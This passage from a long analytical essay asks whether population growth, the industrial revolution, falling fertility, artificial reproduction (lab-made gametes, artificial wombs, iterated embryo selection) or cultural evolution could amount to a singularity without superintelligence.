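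Both the smooth curve and the steps depend on ancient figures that are largely guesses. Nobody counted the world's people in 5000 BC, and Kremer's figures before 200 BC rest on archaeology and anthropology. Agreement between historical series doesn't help much, because they share sources. Kremer took most of his figures from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. The economic historian Angus Maddison also relied heavily on that atlas for the period before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). Hanson's output figures come mostly from Brad DeLong, who derived the early ones from population estimates, so they are not separate evidence that the economy followed the same pattern as the population.

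Kremer had a good answer to part of this objection. Random errors should hide the pattern rather than create it, because if an estimate for some year is too low, growth after that year will look too fast, and small populations will seem to grow quickly. Bias in the people who made the estimates would be more serious, but McEvedy and Jones seem to have expected a different pattern, in which the population jumps after a major invention and then levels off. Kremer got similar results from three other sets of estimates.

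The figures are good enough to show that growth was far faster in 1900 than in 5000 BC, since no plausible error could reverse that, but not to show that it sped up smoothly. Garfinkel wrote *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* to test whether growth had accelerated smoothly since the beginning of farming, and came to doubt it. Roodman also thought it quite plausible that growth had risen in steps. When he fitted his own smooth model to output up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than the model predicted, and output that high had only about a one in ten chance under the model.

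The most recent fit also has a break. Yakovenko's *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), which uses estimates from 10,000 BC to 2023, found that the population grew exponentially until about 3000 BC and that its growth then slowly accelerated. It switched to a much steeper hyperbola only after about 1700, and that curve would have reached infinity in 2030. Without the switch, the world would now have about 0.8 billion people instead of 8 billion.

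Yakovenko attributes the switch to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels. From 1700 to 2000, the amount of carbon dioxide in the air rose in proportion to the population. That fits his explanation but doesn't rule out Kremer's, because people had to invent the steam engine before they could make much use of coal.

### Was the industrial revolution a singularity?

If growth came in steps, the latest step may already have been a singularity. In a short blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argues that the singularity was the industrial revolution and that it was over by the end of 1918.

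Shalizi calls this a "semi-crank pet notion", but he defends it by arguing that the changes people expect from a singularity have already happened. Technology grew exponentially and in ways that even geniuses failed to foresee. Human life changed profoundly, including its social organisation and its effect on nature. Old limits of space and time disappeared, and people embraced the fusion of humanity and machines. Vast systems for processing information also appeared, in the form of markets and bureaucracies rather than the computers of science fiction, and they kept expanding regardless of the effect on the people inside them.

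The industrial revolution does well on the four tests. According to *Hyperbolic growth*, world output took about 600 years to double in the period ending in 1570, but only 40 years in the period ending in 1900. The change also became very hard to reverse, because pre-industrial farming could not feed the population that industry made possible.

Someone who had studied all of history before the nineteenth century would also have wrongly predicted that a larger population would live as poorly as before. For thousands of years, better technology had led to more people and hardly any lasting rise in income. Malthus published this rule in 1798, shortly before it stopped holding. By Kremer's figures, growth in income per head rose from 0.5 per cent a year to 2 per cent over the nineteenth century.

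Whether superintelligence was absent depends on whether markets and bureaucracies count as superintelligences. Shalizi describes them as "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence", although they never stop calculating. Sullivan would have called them superintelligences, but they do not meet Bostrom's threshold.

A sceptic could reply that too much stayed the same. In 1918 people were still born, fell in love, grew old and died much as they had in 1700, and humans still ran every government. The change also took more than a century, which is slow by Vinge's standards. But a less demanding measure of speed, suggested by Yakovenko's figures, is how much changes within one lifetime. Ten thousand years ago the population took 2,800 years to grow by a factor of about 2.7, so nobody could have lived long enough to notice the trend. By the twentieth century, growth was fast enough for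 a person to live through a large part of the transformation. If that is fast enough, and if a new way of making a living is a deep enough break, a singularity without superintelligence has already happened.

### Why 13 November 2026 passed quietly

The population singularity that von Foerster described never happened. The table compares his formula with actual population figures from Kremer for 1960 and 1980 and from Yakovenko for 2023. DeLong (1998) put the population at 6 billion when he wrote.

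| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Annual growth by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.5 billion | 2.1% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | about 6 billion | 3.7% |
| 2023 | 47 billion | 8.1 billion | 26% |
| 2025 | 96 billion | just over 8 billion | 53% |

For some time the formula's predictions were too low. The real population exceeded them in 1980, and the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter only around 1993. By 2025 the formula required the population to grow by 53 per cent in a year, which would mean every woman and girl alive giving birth more than once. Human biology would eventually have stopped the population from following the formula, but people's choices did so decades earlier.

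In Kremer's full model, a population can't respond instantly to better technology, because children take time to arrive and grow up. As inventions come faster, births fall behind and income per head begins to rise. More income means more surviving children while people are poor, but fewer children once they are rich enough, perhaps because time away from work costs more and parents spend more on each child's education. Population growth therefore peaks and declines, so the loop undermines itself. Actual population growth peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s, just after von Foerster's paper came out.

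Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation does leave this choice out, but the last part of the paper is about it. Von Foerster and colleagues wanted a "peoplo-stat", a control that would keep the population steady as a thermostat does a room's temperature. It would have to bring the average family down to slightly more than two children, which they expected to be extraordinarily difficult. Their examples of possible measures included laws and heavy taxes on large families, but in much of the world families shrank without such measures.

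Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that von Foerster never believed in the doomsday. Rocha says he was making a tongue-in-cheek case for curbing population growth before the planet's limits did, and also wanted to show how badly past data predict a system that can regulate itself.

A formula that reaches infinity can still be useful. Sandberg quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who hold that such infinities don't exist in nature but "foreshadow an important transition". Similarly, the rules that describe liquid water stop applying when it boils. On this view, von Foerster's formula correctly signalled a change before about 2027, but that change could have been famine, strict population control or smaller families.

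This weakens any argument from a hyperbolic curve to a technological singularity, because the change may be a slowdown. The change in population growth looks most like the inflexion point in Sandberg's list of meanings of "singularity".

Yakovenko expects the slowdown to become a decline soon. He changed the hyperbolic formula so that it stays finite, and the new curve peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030, then falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko argues that growth can't keep accelerating once its timescale is as short as a human life, much as the patterns in a turbulent fluid break down at very small scales.

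His curve fits the data since 1700 well, but the fit is weak evidence for the decline. He chose a formula that is nearly symmetrical around the peak, so the population falls about as quickly as it rose, and no data from after the peak support this. The forecast will be easy to check, because its maximum is only 2 per cent above the population of 2023.

The end of runaway population growth also matters for the economy. In Kremer's model, wealth speeds up invention because it leads to more people, and therefore more inventors. After about 1960, more and more wealth went into higher incomes and better machines instead. A combine harvester can replace a hundred farm workers, but it doesn't add any inventors. If population growth was what made the economy accelerate, then the economy stopped heading towards a singularity when the population did. The economy's doubling times stopped shrinking in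 the 1970s, which fits this account.

Roodman is less sure that the acceleration is over. In Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, he points out that a larger economy has more capacity to innovate even when women have fewer children. In an older version, published by Open Philanthropy, he also wrote that earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation.

But the earlier slowdowns had different causes. By Kremer's figures, the world population stopped growing in the thirteenth century and shrank in the fourteenth, because of the Mongol invasions and the Black Death. After those disasters, the survivors had land to spare and the old loop started again. The present slowdown comes from prosperity, and more prosperity is unlikely to reverse it.

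### What happens if the population shrinks?

A population that stopped growing could still produce new ideas every year, but one that keeps shrinking might not produce enough to sustain economic growth. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth*, takes this possibility seriously because fertility in rich countries is already too low to keep their populations steady.

His simplest model keeps Kremer's assumption that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the population. The population now falls at a constant rate η, so the growth rate of knowledge falls at the same rate. If knowledge starts at A₀ and is growing at the rate g₀, then after t years it has reached

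A = A₀ exp[(g₀/η)(1 − e^(−ηt))]

As t increases, the last term approaches zero, and knowledge levels off at A₀ exp(g₀/η). Suppose knowledge is growing by 2 per cent a year when the population begins to fall by 1 per cent a year. Knowledge never exceeds e² (about 7.4) times its starting level. After a century, the population has fallen to 37 per cent of its original size and knowledge is growing by only 0.74 per cent a year.

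Living standards reach a limit because a shrinking population can do only a finite amount of thinking. If the population falls by 1 per cent a year, all future years of human life add up to what today's population would live in a century. Future people can therefore make only as many advances as today's population would make in that century at its present rate. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet", in which living standards stop rising while humanity gradually disappears.

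The ceiling is much lower if ideas are getting harder to find. Jones uses estimates by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who studied how much research a given rate of progress requires in different fields. Based on these estimates and the same 2 per cent growth and 1 per cent decline, knowledge could reach only about 1.9 to 2.5 times its present level.

Recent evidence on falling birth rates is more encouraging. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott studied the subject in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (2026). Straus reports in *Andrew Scott on Baby Busts and Growth Booms* that they found lower birth rates have not reduced GDP. According to a summary from MIT, the future of the world's economies will depend on technology and policy as well as demography.

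Their finding is a good reason not to expect an ageing country to become poor, but it doesn't test Jones's result. A country with few children can use ideas from everywhere else, and the world's population more than tripled over the past 70 years. Jones's model describes what would happen if the whole world stopped adding inventors. His argument is weaker where it assumes that the decline goes on forever. He acknowledges that groups with large families could become a larger share of the population, and growth would then resume.

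People might also keep the loop going by giving each researcher better tools. Sandberg describes a model in which growth can run away even with a fixed population, because the economy reinvests part of its output in research equipment. This happens only if doubling both the equipment and the existing stock of knowledge more than doubles the rate at which new knowledge appears.

Bloom's estimates suggest that this condition is very hard to meet. They imply that progress gets harder as knowledge accumulates, because the easy discoveries have already been made. To overcome that, doubling the equipment would have to multiply the number of new ideas by more than four on one set of estimates, and by more than eight on the other. Telescopes and laboratories are unlikely to have that large an effect if the number of people using them stays the same, so the loop needs more researchers. If people don't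 have enough children to supply them, the extra researchers would have to be machines, but these need not be any smarter than the people they work with.

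## Would the end of biological reproduction be a singularity?

People mean three different things by the loss of human reproduction. In depopulation, people have too few children to replace themselves. In technological reproduction, people still have children, but only with the help of laboratories and machines. In succession, things that are not anyone's children, such as robots, take people's place in the world.

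Discussions often treat succession, depopulation and technological reproduction as the same thing, even though a remedy for one could bring about another. For example, a government worried about depopulation might pay for artificial wombs, which would bring technological reproduction closer. Succession depends on what machines can do, while the other two depend mostly on family life and biology.

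### Too few children

The average woman had about five children in 1950, according to the IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025). The figure was 3.31 in 1990 and is now about 2.25, according to the UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024). Without migration, a population needs about 2.1 children per woman to keep its size in the long run. The number is above two partly because some children die before they can have children.

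Researchers disagree about when global fertility will fall below the replacement level. The UN expects the population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then shrink slightly by 2100. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think fertility has probably fallen below replacement already. They put the worldwide replacement level nearer 2.2 children per woman, because more children die in poor countries (Aris, 2026, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*). They expect the population to peak at only about 9 billion, around 2056.

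Recent counts give them some support. Births in 37 countries were 9.3 per cent below the UN's projection. According to their abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), 219 of 236 countries also have a downward trend of their own, and none of these trends is levelling off. The date of the crossing is still uncertain. In an earlier interview, Thompson's *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, Fernández-Villaverde placed it in 2023.

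Some countries have fertility rates far below replacement. Singapore's rate fell to 0.87 in 2025, and Chinese births fell from 9.54 million in 2024 to 7.92 million in 2025, according to Global Times' *China records 7.92 million births in 2025 as birth rate declines* (2026). South Korea is a partial counterexample. Births there rose 14.3 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, the fastest rise for that period since records began in 1981, according to The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026).

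The Korean recovery shows that a very low fertility rate can rise again, but it may not last. Part of it comes from a larger number of people in their thirties, and marriages fell by 11.7 per cent in September. The fertility rate that month was 0.95, less than half the replacement level, and deaths outnumbered births by 4,705, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's births rise for 27th month in September* (2026).

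Even very low fertility would take centuries to empty the world. In *Long-term population projections*, Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2023) followed the UN's figures to 2100 and then assumed that fertility in every country moves gradually towards the same rate. At 1.2 children per woman, the recent average in East Asia, the population falls to 1 billion in about 2340 and to half a billion by 2380. At 1.5, the rate in Europe, it falls to 1 billion about 60 years later and to half a billion about 90 years later. About 120 billion people have been born so far, and in these scenarios only about 30 billion more would ever be born.

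Spears and colleagues also asked what would happen if fertility recovered. If it began to return to replacement level in 2125, the population would settle at about 8 billion. If the recovery began in 2175, the population might settle at only 2 to 4 billion. Delay therefore has lasting effects, but people could still choose to have more children at any point.

On this timescale, depopulation alone hardly looks like a singularity. In *The dawn of the posthuman age* (2025), published on his economics blog Noahpinion, Noah Smith thinks low fertility and digital technology together could change human life roughly as much as the industrial revolution did, even if the economy never booms. He describes how the two reinforce each other. People who live much of their lives online feel less need for a family, so more of them never form couples or have children. As numbers fall and towns empty, those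 who remain depend even more on online company. They also do less on their own, because videos, forums and language models give them everyone else's accumulated work.

The link between phones and childlessness is the weakest part of this argument. Smith bases it on timing and on correlations in China and Africa, and says better research is needed. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick conclude that none of the commonly cited causes explains the pattern. They also found that the part of fertility that countries share peaked in 1978, long before the smartphone. Korean births have now risen for 27 months in a row, even though Koreans still use their phones.

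Smith's economic fears are also disputable. He expects an ageing population to slow productivity, and cites Jones's result that fewer people would eventually produce fewer ideas. But Acemoglu and colleagues found more labour-saving patents and faster productivity growth where birth rates were lower. They argue that when young workers are scarce, firms invent substitutes for them.

Smith ends by suggesting that the change now under way may be no greater than the one that separated people raised on farms before the modern age from their grandchildren, whom they would also have found very odd. But Smith calls that earlier change the most important thing that ever happened to our species. A change of that size could be a singularity even if it felt ordinary to the people living through it.

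### What technology would have to replace

The British biologist J. B. S. Haldane gave an early forecast of technological reproduction in *Daedalus, or Science and the Future* (1924). He used the word "ectogenesis" for growing a fetus outside the body. Part of the book is a fictional essay by a Cambridge student 150 years later. In the essay, two scientists produce the first ectogenetic child in 1951, using an ovary they have kept alive from a woman who died in an aeroplane accident. By 1968 France produces 60,000 such children a year. By the student's own time, fewer than 30 per cent of children in England are "born of woman".

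Haldane's scientists master conception and gestation within a few years of each other. In reality, only conception has moved outside the body. The first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which sperm fertilises an egg in a dish, was born in 1978. Assisted reproduction now accounts for more than 10 per cent of births in Spain, according to *Creados óvulos humanos fecundables a partir de células de la piel* (Vazquez, 2026). All of these children still grew in a woman's womb, and nearly all came from eggs and sperm made in human bodies.

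In vitro gametogenesis means making eggs or sperm in the laboratory from other cells of the body. In 2016 Katsuhiko Hayashi's group in Japan turned mouse skin cells into stem cells that can become any type of cell, then turned those into eggs. The eggs produced healthy pups that later had pups of their own.

Human eggs have proved much harder to make. The American company Conception announced in *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026) that it had turned blood cells into stem cells and grown these into tiny artificial ovaries containing early eggs. The surrounding ovary cells also came from stem cells. An early egg must mature before sperm can fertilise it, and Conception has not yet grown one to maturity.

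A group at Oregon Health & Science University uses a method that skips most of an egg's development. Body cells have 46 chromosomes in 23 pairs, but a mature egg contributes only one from each pair. The researchers replace the chromosomes of a donated egg with the nucleus of a skin cell. The egg then makes the nucleus divide before it has copied its DNA, so about half the chromosomes are discarded.

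The difficulty is discarding exactly one chromosome from each pair. *Induction of somatic cell haploidy by premature cell division* (Mikhalchenko, Marti Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) found that mouse chromosomes often separated correctly in inbred strains, where the two chromosomes in each pair are nearly identical, but not in hybrids. Humans are more like the hybrids. Even in mice, live births ranged from none out of 118 transferred embryos to 3 out of 81, according to the review *In vitro gametogenesis* (2024).

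In 2025 the Oregon group reported 82 human eggs made this way. After fertilisation, about 9 per cent developed for around six days, the stage at which clinics normally transfer embryos, and all of these had abnormal chromosomes. The method could give a woman without working eggs a genetic child, but it needs a donated egg for every egg it makes, so human reproduction would still depend on ovaries.

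In May 2026 Paterna Biosciences (2026), a company in Utah, announced that it had grown human sperm outside the body and used them to fertilise eggs and form embryos. It started with tissue from the testicles, which already contains the cells that normally become sperm. The method could help men whose sperm fail to develop, but it still depends on the testicles for those cells. Treatment will need years of further research and regulation, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah company says it has grown human sperm in a lab* (2026).

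Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania instead turned skin or blood cells into stem cells, combined them with support cells from developing mouse testicles and transplanted the result into live mice, as described in Penn Today's *New Penn Vet research moves science closer to a solution* (2026). Some of the human cells began the type of cell division that leads to sperm, but none matured fully, according to EARA's *Human and monkey stem cells develop into early sperm in mice*.

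Clinics can remove a few cells from an embryo and test them for abnormal chromosomes or inherited diseases. Some American companies now rank embryos by polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait such as height or intelligence. Britain's regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, allows testing only for serious conditions that it has approved, so British clinics may not select embryos for predicted intelligence. British law also bars clinics from using laboratory-made eggs or sperm in treatment.

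Gestation is the step in reproduction furthest from replacement. In 2017 Emily Partridge and colleagues at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia kept premature lambs alive for up to four weeks in bags of fluid. Each lamb's own heart pumped blood through the umbilical cord to a device that added oxygen. The lambs were about as developed as human babies born at 23 or 24 weeks. In 2023 advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration discussed what evidence a first trial in very premature babies would require.

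Such a device takes over only after the womb has supported the first half of pregnancy. At the start of pregnancy, British law forbids growing a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. No machine can support a human pregnancy between two weeks and about 22 weeks. During that time the embryo forms its organs and the placenta connects it to the mother's blood supply, so building a complete artificial womb would take much more than making the lamb bag last longer.

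### The point of no return

Using a technology does not remove the ability it replaces. Even if every child for the next century grew in an artificial womb, girls would still have ovaries and wombs. If the machines then failed, people could go back to pregnancy, although many would die in childbirth until doctors and midwives relearned their skills.

The point of no return comes when the people who can still conceive, carry and deliver a child without the machinery are too few to keep a population going. Even if 99 per cent of today's 8.2 billion people lost the ability, the remaining 82 million could repopulate the world, provided they survived the collapse and could find one another. By Kremer's estimates, about as many people lived on Earth in the first millennium BC. Modern civilisation could come to depend on the machinery long before the species did.

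Humans would become genetically dependent on reproductive technology only slowly. Without treatment, people with severe inherited infertility leave few descendants, so the genes responsible stay rare. Technology lets these genes spread. For example, some men produce almost no sperm because part of their Y chromosome is missing, and if a clinic helps them have sons, the sons inherit the defect. But such a defect would take a great many generations to reach nearly everyone.

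Deliberate breeding can be much faster. By breeding commercial turkeys for heavy breasts, farmers unintentionally left the males unable to mate properly, and within decades the industry came to depend on artificial insemination. People could similarly lose the ability to reproduce unaided if laboratories selected embryos for other traits over many generations and never checked whether the resulting adults still had it. A society that had stopped using pregnancy might not notice the loss until it needed the ability again.

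### Could repeated embryo selection make the change fast?

The strongest case for a rapid change combines laboratory-made eggs and sperm with embryo selection. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, considered what would happen if laboratories could breed several generations of embryos without waiting for any of them to grow up. Each cycle would have four steps:

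1. Fertilise eggs in the laboratory and read the DNA of the embryos.
2. Keep the embryos with the best scores and take stem cells from them.
3. Turn the stem cells into new eggs and sperm.
4. Combine eggs and sperm from different embryos, and begin again.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that the new eggs and sperm might mature in six months or less. Ten generations would then take about five years, compared with 250 years when parents have children at 25.

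Shulman and Bostrom estimated how many IQ points selection might add on average:

| Method | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 embryos | 4.2 points |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 points |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 points |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 points |
| Best of 10, for 5 generations | less than 65 points |
| Best of 10, for 10 generations | less than 130 points |

The single-round figures fit a simple calculation. If the predictable genetic differences between a couple's embryos have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 7.5 points, the best of ten embryos will on average be 1.54 standard deviations, or 11.5 points, above the mean. The best of a thousand will on average be 3.24 standard deviations above it. Using a hundred times as many embryos gives little more than twice the gain, whereas a new round starts from the improved embryos and reshuffles their genes.

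These estimates assume much better genetic prediction than existed in 2014. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Branwen (2016) calculated that measured common genetic variants could explain about a third of the variation in intelligence scores. At that level, choosing the best of ten embryos could add at most about 9 points. In a 2019 paper in *Cell*, Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that the gain with the predictors in actual use was about 2.5 points.

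The scores might also predict badly after several rounds of selection. Researchers build them by comparing the DNA of living people, but by then the embryos would carry combinations of genes that no living person has. Nobody could find out whether the scores still worked until the children were old enough to test. Faults in the laboratory-made eggs and sperm could build up from one round to the next.

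Few people currently want such a service. Between 13 and 28 per cent of respondents approved of testing embryos for intelligence in the surveys listed in *Iterated embryo selection*, an EA Forum reference article. Shulman and Bostrom reply that attitudes to IVF were similar before the first IVF birth in 1978 and improved dramatically afterwards.

Even if all of this worked after five years in the laboratory, any effect on society would take much longer, because the children would need about twenty years to grow up. The world has about 135 million births a year, so if every child born from some day on came from a selected embryo, they would number 2.7 billion after two decades, less than a third of the population.

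The process also doesn't qualify as a singularity without superintelligence, because its aim is to make people much more intelligent. A gain of 100 IQ points would take an average person beyond the range that IQ tests can measure, and Bostrom thinks that biological enhancement could produce at least weak forms of superintelligence. If it did, and those people then transformed the world, superintelligence would have caused the change.

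Laboratories could select for health or long life instead of intelligence. That would avoid superintelligence, but it would also remove the main reason to expect everything else to speed up, which is that cleverer people would make discoveries faster. Human bodies would still change, but the change would spread no faster than new children could replace older people.

### How the two scenarios do on the four tests

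Spears and colleagues project that, at 1.2 children per woman, the population would halve in 40 years when the decline is fastest. In the middle of the twentieth century, the population doubled in 37 years. Depopulation could therefore become almost as fast as the earlier population explosion, but only after 2300.

The move from home births to hospital births is a fair comparison for technological reproduction. In 1900 fewer than 5 per cent of American births were in hospitals, and by 1970 nearly all were. Assisted reproduction has spread more slowly, and accounts for only about a tenth of births in Spain almost half a century after the first IVF baby. Artificial wombs might spread faster if they proved safer than pregnancy, but for decades afterwards most adults would still be people born from pregnancies.

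**A lasting break.** Depopulation would change who lives on Earth and how old they are. If the world settled at 1.2 children per woman, there would be about 150 people over 65 for every 100 of working age, three times Japan's 2019 ratio. But this is hard to call irreversible while people can still decide to have larger families. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick argue that "nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to 2.1", which is a reason to expect the decline to continue but doesn't prove that it must. Technological reproduction would clearly be a lasting break after the point of no return. Before then, people could abandon it, though they would lose a great deal by doing so.

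Demographers have predicted fertility poorly. For decades they assumed that birth rates would settle slightly above two, according to The Free Press. In 2019 the UN expected the population to reach 10.9 billion by 2100 and keep growing, and it didn't project a peak this century until 2022, according to Our World in Data. But fertility is only one input to population forecasts, and the method still works. Nearly everyone who will be 65 in 2090 has already been born, so demographers can say a good deal about that generation's maximum size.

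Artificial wombs could make forecasts even less reliable. Birth rates now depend on how many women are willing to become pregnant. A government with enough artificial wombs could decide the number of births, so demographers would have to predict government policy instead. It could also reverse depopulation if it found people to raise the children. Pregnancy is only a small part of the effort and expense of having a child, so artificial wombs alone might hardly change how many children families choose to have.

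Depopulation does not require superintelligence. Neither does technological reproduction, which needs only ordinary scientists and doctors, as long as nobody uses repeated selection to produce superior minds.

Depopulation is therefore neither fast nor permanent enough to be a singularity. Technological reproduction has a better claim, because once humans depended on machines to reproduce, one of the oldest facts of human life would have changed permanently. It still looks more like the Neolithic Revolution than Vinge's singularity, since the change could be deep without being sudden.

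### Would human nature survive?

Kaj Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* gives a reason to think that removing biological limits would change far more than how babies are made. It begins with a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman put the RNA of a virus, its genetic material, in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself. He then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The RNA no longer needed to infect cells or make a protein coat, so the strands that copied themselves fastest took over. After 74 generations, a strand of 4,500 units had shrunk to 220.

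Sotala argues that people are in a similar position. We tell stories, enjoy company and love our families partly because these traits helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. If technology makes such traits unnecessary, people or other beings without them could outcompete those who keep them. His most extreme examples include merged minds and computer copies of brains that multiply much faster than families can. Those are cases of succession, but the same reasoning applies to artificial wombs. If reproduction no longer required anyone to want a child, the groups that manufactured the most children could become the majority, whatever they were like.

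One reply is that a child's origin matters much less than its upbringing. People conceived by IVF learn to speak, quarrel, make friends and fall in love like anyone else, and adopted children belong fully to families they share no recent ancestry with. If people raised children gestated in artificial wombs, those children would inherit human languages and customs and continue human life. Sotala himself accepts that storytelling and enjoying company have survived every change so far, from the campfire to television.

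The timescale also favours this reply. Seventy-four human generations take nearly two thousand years, and the cave fish in Sotala's own example take up to a few thousand years to lose their sight. Competition between groups could work faster, because a group can grow without waiting for its genes to change. But as long as every child needs many years of care from adults, a group that lost all interest in children would have trouble raising the next generation.

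The reply holds only if people still raise the children. An artificial womb replaces nine months of a parent's work, and machines that could feed, comfort and teach a child would replace most of the rest. A state or company that had both could produce a generation without parents. Those children would still be human in body, but nobody knows how much of ordinary human life they would learn, or want to pass on.

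## Can adaptation through tools replace biological evolution?

When the climate turns cold, a wild species may need many generations to evolve thicker fur, but people can sew coats before the next winter. In *The Law of Evolution as a Maximal Principle* (1945), Alfred Lotka, an American mathematician who studied populations, called the development of tools and instruments "exosomatic" evolution, meaning evolution outside the body. A microscope extends the eye and a crane extends the arm, with no change in anatomy. Lotka considered this kind of evolution far faster than adaptation through selective survival.

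Some researchers now think that culture, meaning everything people learn from one another, is replacing genes as the main way humans adapt. That would break with almost all of the earlier history of life, and it would not require anyone to be more intelligent than people are now.

### Why techniques spread faster than genes

A child gets its genes from two parents and can't exchange them for better ones later, so a useful mutation becomes common only if its carriers leave more descendants. Suppose one person in a thousand has a mutation that gives its carriers 5 per cent more surviving children. In the simplest model, half the population will carry it after about 140 generations, or 3,500 years. But a technique can pass between any two people who meet. If one person in a thousand knows it, and everyone who knows it teaches one other person a year, half the population will know it in about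 ten years. People can also improve a technique on purpose, whereas mutations are random.

Timothy Waring, an economist at the University of Maine, and Zachary Wood, an ecologist there, have developed the most detailed recent theory of this shift. Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, the preprint of a paper that *BioScience* published in 2025, compare genes and culture using the breeder's equation:

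ΔZ = h²S/G

ΔZ is how much the average value of a trait changes per year. S is how far the individuals who pass the trait on differ from the average, h² is the share of that difference that reaches the next generation, and G is the length of a generation. For genes, G is the age at which people have children, usually between 20 and 30 years. For culture, it is the time between learning something and passing it on, which can be a few seconds. If S and h² were the same for both, a skill passed on after one year would change 25 times as fast as a genetic trait passed on after 25 years.

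S may also be larger for culture, because learners can copy the best potter in the village but can't choose their parents. The effect of h² is less clear, because people often copy badly, although a good teacher corrects their mistakes. Waring and Wood offer the equation as an aid to thinking, and it doesn't show how fast real cultures change.

### How much faster is culture in practice?

In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (2012), the archaeologist Charles Perreault compared 573 rates of change in objects such as arrowheads, pots and houses with 503 rates of change in the bodies of living and fossil animals. The cultural rates are all for changes in simple measurements, such as the length of a blade or the thickness of a pot.

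Evolution looks faster when measured over short periods, so comparing average rates would mislead. Finches may evolve larger beaks over a few years and then smaller ones again, so the yearly changes are large but the change over a century is small. Perreault found the same pattern in human technology, so he estimated the typical change over periods of the same length.

| Period | Typical change in animal bodies | Typical change in technologies |
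|---|---|---|
| About a month | 1% | 1% |
| 1 year | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| 1,000 years | 6% | 42% |

Over a thousand years, the technologies changed at nearly six times the rate of the animals. Many of the animals breed within months, so the fairest comparison for humans is change per generation, which favours culture more. When Perreault measured it this way, counting a human generation as 20 years, culture changed faster over every period. Culture lets a long-lived species change as quickly as a short-lived one.

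Six times is far less than the thousands of times Vinge suggested when he compared human problem-solving with natural selection. Part of the reason is that Perreault measured size, not usefulness. If hunters replaced their bows with rifles, measuring arrowheads wouldn't show the improvement. He also points out that archaeologists often can't tell a very rapid change from the arrival of a new people, so his sample probably leaves out some of the fastest changes.

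But tradition can slow cultural change. Japanese smiths made swords in essentially the same way for nearly 700 years, and people who break with custom may face punishment. Perreault doesn't know whether his results apply to laws, customs or modern computing.

Perreault's results also weaken one common argument for acceleration. Archaeologists can usually date recent objects more precisely than ancient ones, so they measure recent change over shorter periods, which alone makes that change look faster. He concludes that this effect explains at least part of the apparent speed-up in the archaeological record.

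### Is culture replacing genes?

*Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition* (Waring and Wood, 2021) reviews earlier research and concludes that culture is gradually replacing genes as the main human system of inheritance. Its central idea is cultural pre-emption, in which people solve a problem through culture before natural selection can solve it genetically.

Humans have adapted to drinking milk through both evolution and tools. Most mammals lose the ability to digest milk sugar after infancy. When some human groups began to keep dairy animals, adults who could still digest it had an advantage, and over thousands of years the genes responsible became common in those groups. Today, an adult who can't digest milk can take a pill or buy a substitute, so the genes make little difference to survival. Glasses, wisdom-tooth removal and fertility treatment have similar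 effects.

Pre-emption doesn't stop genetic evolution. As long as some people have more children than others, and genes have some influence on who does, the genes of the larger families will spread. Waring and Wood accept that some populations show clear evidence of selection for fertility. They also predict that medicine will allow harmful genes to accumulate, which would make people more dependent on medicine. In that case, culture would change the direction of genetic evolution as well as reduce its importance.

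Waring and Wood also argue that culture shifts evolution from individuals to groups. If a hundred people each spend a year inventing the same tool, that takes a hundred years of work in total, but if one person invents it and the others each spend a week learning it, it takes about three. Groups that share knowledge can do better than the same people working separately, and only groups can provide many modern solutions, such as hospitals and sewers.

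Competition between groups can spread even a way of life that is bad for many of the people who live it. The first farmers were less healthy than the hunter-gatherers before them, but farming states were larger and better armed, and they took over most of the world.

Biologists have objected that human groups are too unstable for such a transition. The evolutionary biologist Stephen Stearns argued that people migrate too much for groups to stay genetically distinct, so natural selection can't act strongly on whole groups. Eörs Szathmáry, who helped found the theory of these transitions, thought human groups were too short-lived. Waring and Wood reply that the groups need to differ only in culture. When people move to a new country, their genes mix with the local population's, but their children may grow up speaking its language and obeying its laws. The two countries can therefore remain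 culturally distinct and keep competing.

This answers the objection about genes better than the objection about loose groups. A person can belong to a nation, a church and a company at once, and leave any of them. Waring and Wood say that membership need not be exclusive or permanent, but they also say that nobody can easily predict which type of group will matter most. Until someone can predict that, almost any successful organisation could count as evidence for the theory.

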